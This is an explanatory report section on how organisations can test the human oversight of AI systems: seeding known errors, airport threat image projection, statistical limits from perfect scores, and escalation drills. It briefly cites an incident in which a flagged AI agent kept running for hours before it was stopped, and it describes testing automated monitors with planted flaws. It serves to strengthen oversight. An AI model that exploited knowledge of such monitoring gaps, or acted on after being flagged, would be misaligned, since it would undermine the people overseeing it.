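To test its oversight, an organisation needs to state what the oversight is supposed to do. It can do this with the template that Gaube and colleagues applied to a hiring system. The template covers the task, the people and tools that oversee it, and the process they follow. The hiring system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The table condenses their entries and adds a last column with a test that each entry suggests.

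| Part of the template | Entry for the hiring system | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess applicants' fit without unfair discrimination | Do equally suitable groups get similar scores? |
| AI system | Poor audio lowers accuracy, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English | Do managers notice a garbled transcript? |
| Users and organisation | A hiring manager decides whom to invite, and must work quickly | Do the checks survive a busy week? |
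| Oversight technology | A warning about transcription errors, and a dashboard of fairness measures | Does anyone notice if the warning stops working? |
| Oversight staff | The manager checks individuals, a technician checks the whole system, and a compliance officer assesses fairness | Does each know which problems are theirs? |
| Monitor and assess risk | The manager checks audio and transcripts, and the technician compares scores across groups | Does the technician spot a shift in one group's scores? |
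| Decide | Each person uses their own discretion | Do two managers treat the same case alike? |
| Intervene | The manager ignores the score, or the technician or compliance officer stops the tool | How long does stopping it take? |

The template has a field for how the oversight technology might fail, but the hiring example has no entry for it. Gaube and colleagues let users skip fields, but an organisation that skips this one may never plan for a warning that doesn't work. The template also calls for known failure modes, so a completed form, like any other list of them, omits failures that nobody has yet identified.

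The organisation can then mark each claim on the form as measured or assumed. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use, does this for the success rate of human review.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have long tested security screeners with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the software immediately shows her whether it inserted one. The defence technology company QinetiQ has supported the UK's regulated scheme for over 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

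The best evidence on whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on inserted images were more likely to catch the real items, but screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing groups and following trends, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

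Screeners may learn what inserted images look like, which is the known weakness of this method. Some have told researchers they recognised a threat because it looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on images from an airport's own system. About one inserted threat in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lay flat. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimated that correcting it would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

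The choice of bag had a larger effect, with detection falling by about ten percentage points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags and trays. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. For AI oversight, this suggests an organisation should put seeded errors into long, messy cases as well as easy ones.

Reusing test pictures can also make scores hard to interpret. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, so some could have stayed in use throughout.

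Inserted threats can also lead a screener to dismiss a real one. Real bombs are so rare that almost every bomb she sees is a test. If the software then indicates that it inserted nothing, she may conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend covert tests as well. An organisation that reviews contracts could do the same by sending a complete fake contract through its normal intake, so that the review software doesn't treat it as a test.

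### Seeding errors in an AI system's output

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but that none has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same method on testers recruited for the purpose. The procedure below applies the method to an organisation's own staff who review contract summaries.

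1. **Choose the types of error.** Most should be failures that reviewers know about, in realistic forms. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer of financial briefs, seeds mistakes that a hurried analyst might make, such as last quarter's figure or another company's. At least one type should be something nobody has told the reviewers about, chosen by a person who doesn't write their training.
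2. **Include omissions.** People who plant errors may think first of wrong statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions.
3. **Hide the timing.** Reviewers know that the programme exists but not when an error will appear. The errors should be rare, because frequent ones would make reviewers more watchful than usual. Reviewers also keep their normal workload and time limits.
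4. **Prevent real harm.** The software holds back every seeded summary, even if the reviewer approves it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose the same for agents, with the system blocking a test action before it takes effect. A named person keeps a list of all seeded cases and removes them afterwards.
5. **Record the four steps separately.** Before the test, the organiser checks whether the reviewer's screen gives access to the evidence. The reviewer's flag shows that she noticed something, her written reason shows whether she understood it, and the time of her correction or escalation shows whether she acted soon enough. A short conversation the same day can reveal what she saw in a case she approved.
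6. **Report expected and unexpected types apart.** As with the training course, a combined score would hide the difference.

The invented results below come from 60 seeded errors. In 40 summaries, the AI left out a limit on liability, an error reviewers had practised spotting. In the other 20, it included a clause from another supplier's contract, an error nobody had mentioned to them.

| Errors that reached each step | Missing liability limit | Clause from another contract |
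|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 40 | 20 |
| Visible | 40 | 12 |
| Noticed | 32 | 6 |
| Understood | 30 | 3 |
| Acted on in time | 28 | 2 |
| **Caught** | **70%** | **10%** |

The overall score is 50%, but it would have been 60% with 50 errors of the familiar type and 10 of the unfamiliar type. Looking at the steps separately also shows what to repair. In eight of the 20 unfamiliar cases, the screen gave no access to the contract the clause came from. A link to the contract might have helped in those cases, but retraining would not have.

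To measure false alarms as well, a second reader can check a sample of the real summaries that reviewers rejected.

### What a perfect score rules out

If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, her chance of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

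Catching all 30 errors in a test rules out only miss rates above about 10%, and catching all 300 in a larger test rules out only those above about 1%. A reviewer who misses one error in 20 would still get a perfect score on 30 errors about a fifth of the time.

The limit also applies only to the group as a whole. If the 300 errors consist of ten types with 30 of each, the limit for any one type is still 10%. If ten reviewers share them equally, the 1% limit describes the team's average, and the weakest reviewer could be well above it.

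Testing reviewers on many seeded errors takes time. A reviewer who reads 50 summaries a day, one of them seeded, needs six weeks to encounter 30 errors and more than a year to encounter 300. Ten reviewers would together encounter 300 in six weeks.

The 3/n rule doesn't cover types of failure that nobody thought to include, however many errors the organisation seeds. The rule depends on the seeded errors being a random sample of the errors that matter, and a failure that nobody imagined could not have been in the sample. A reviewer could catch all 300 seeded wrong figures and then miss every summary that mixes up two contracts.

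The unannounced type of failure reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because someone still had to think of it, even if the reviewers don't expect it. Using a different unannounced type each round would give the organisation a rough idea of how its reviewers handle unfamiliar failures, but not a statistical limit on how often they miss them.

### Second readings, near misses and drills

A second reading of approved summaries can find errors that nobody planted. The organisation gives a random sample to a skilled reader who has more time than the first reviewer and doesn't know their verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such audits as a check for rubber-stamping.

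The sample also helps estimate what share of real errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers correct 100 faulty summaries in a month and approve 9,900. A second reader finds errors in 6 of 300 approved summaries, or 2%, which suggests about 198 errors among all 9,900. By that estimate, the reviewers caught 100 of about 298 errors, or 34%. With only six errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be between about 19% and 52%. It could be lower still if the second reader missed some errors.

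Organisations find some errors only months later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how serious each of these errors was, how long it took to find and what kind of human review the output had received. If most of the serious errors had passed a quick approval, the organisation knows to strengthen that kind of review.

Near-miss reports cover errors that did no harm, whether because someone caught them or by luck. They can reveal failures that no tester imagined, and testers can then seed similar errors in the next round. A useful report includes how the reviewer noticed the problem. If she noticed a wrong clause only because she had negotiated that contract herself, her colleagues would probably have missed it.

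The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when staff become more willing to report. US aviation has encouraged reporting by protecting people who come forward. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

Drills test what happens after someone raises the alarm. The organiser sends a test case up the whole escalation path and times each stage until somebody has stopped the harm. Hsu and colleagues suggest also recording whether the right trigger fired, what information reached the recipient and what the agent did during the delay.

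A drill that times only the first response can be misleading. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. If a drill had ended when the review began, the measured response time would have been at most 18 minutes.

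A drill should also test the path with many cases at once. If one specialist needs ten minutes for each case, the last of 30 simultaneous cases waits almost five hours before she starts on it, a delay that a single test case wouldn't reveal. The organiser can run the drill on a busy afternoon with the usual recipient away, and test the backup route at the same time, because one event can slow both, as San Francisco's blackout did with Waymo's queue and its emergency hotline. Staff need an agreed phrase that means "this is real", in case a real emergency begins during the exercise.

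All these results describe one version of the system. Hsu and colleagues propose suspending an agent's assurance profile, the record of evidence that it works within set limits, when a listed change occurs, such as a new model version. The suspension lasts until the agent passes a retest. After such a change, the organisation should also retest its reviewers with new seeded errors, because errors made from the old version's summaries could stand out by their style. A new review screen or a heavier caseload is also a reason to retest.

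### Cost, trust and punishment

Planting an error in one summary in 50 takes up about 2% of reviewers' time. Preparing the errors takes more work. At 20 minutes each, 300 errors would take 100 hours, and the organisation would have to keep replacing them. A small organisation may do better with 30 errors a year, with results pooled across its staff, plus a second reading of some approved cases. Organisations that use the same AI system could also share a library of errors. The effort is hardest to justify for low-stakes work, where a missed error does little harm.

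Staff may reasonably object to a test that deceives them and records how they work. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planting errors, acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews. In Germany, a works council has a legal say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour. Managers can reduce the deception by announcing the programme, agreeing its rules with staff and revealing each planted error soon after the decision. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the software was scoring them, and the scores still predicted their performance in covert tests.

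Punishing individuals for low scores is unfair unless the scores are based on many errors. Suppose 20 equally good reviewers each catch 80% of errors on average. If each sees 20 seeded errors, there is more than an 80% chance that at least one reviewer will catch 13 or fewer, so a manager who disciplines anyone below 70% would probably punish someone for bad luck.

Buser and colleagues quantified this using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Group comparisons need a reliability of at least 0.7, which required about 100 inserted images per screener when the images were hard enough. Scores with consequences for individuals need at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 images. A contract reviewer who received one seeded error a day would need roughly eight to sixteen months to see that many.

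Some consequences are still appropriate. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. If a reviewer repeatedly approves documents without opening them, her manager should address it, but only after checking whether her caseload leaves time to open them. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. This encourages screeners to focus on spotting the tests and to warn colleagues when one appears, which would raise scores without making anyone better at catching real errors.
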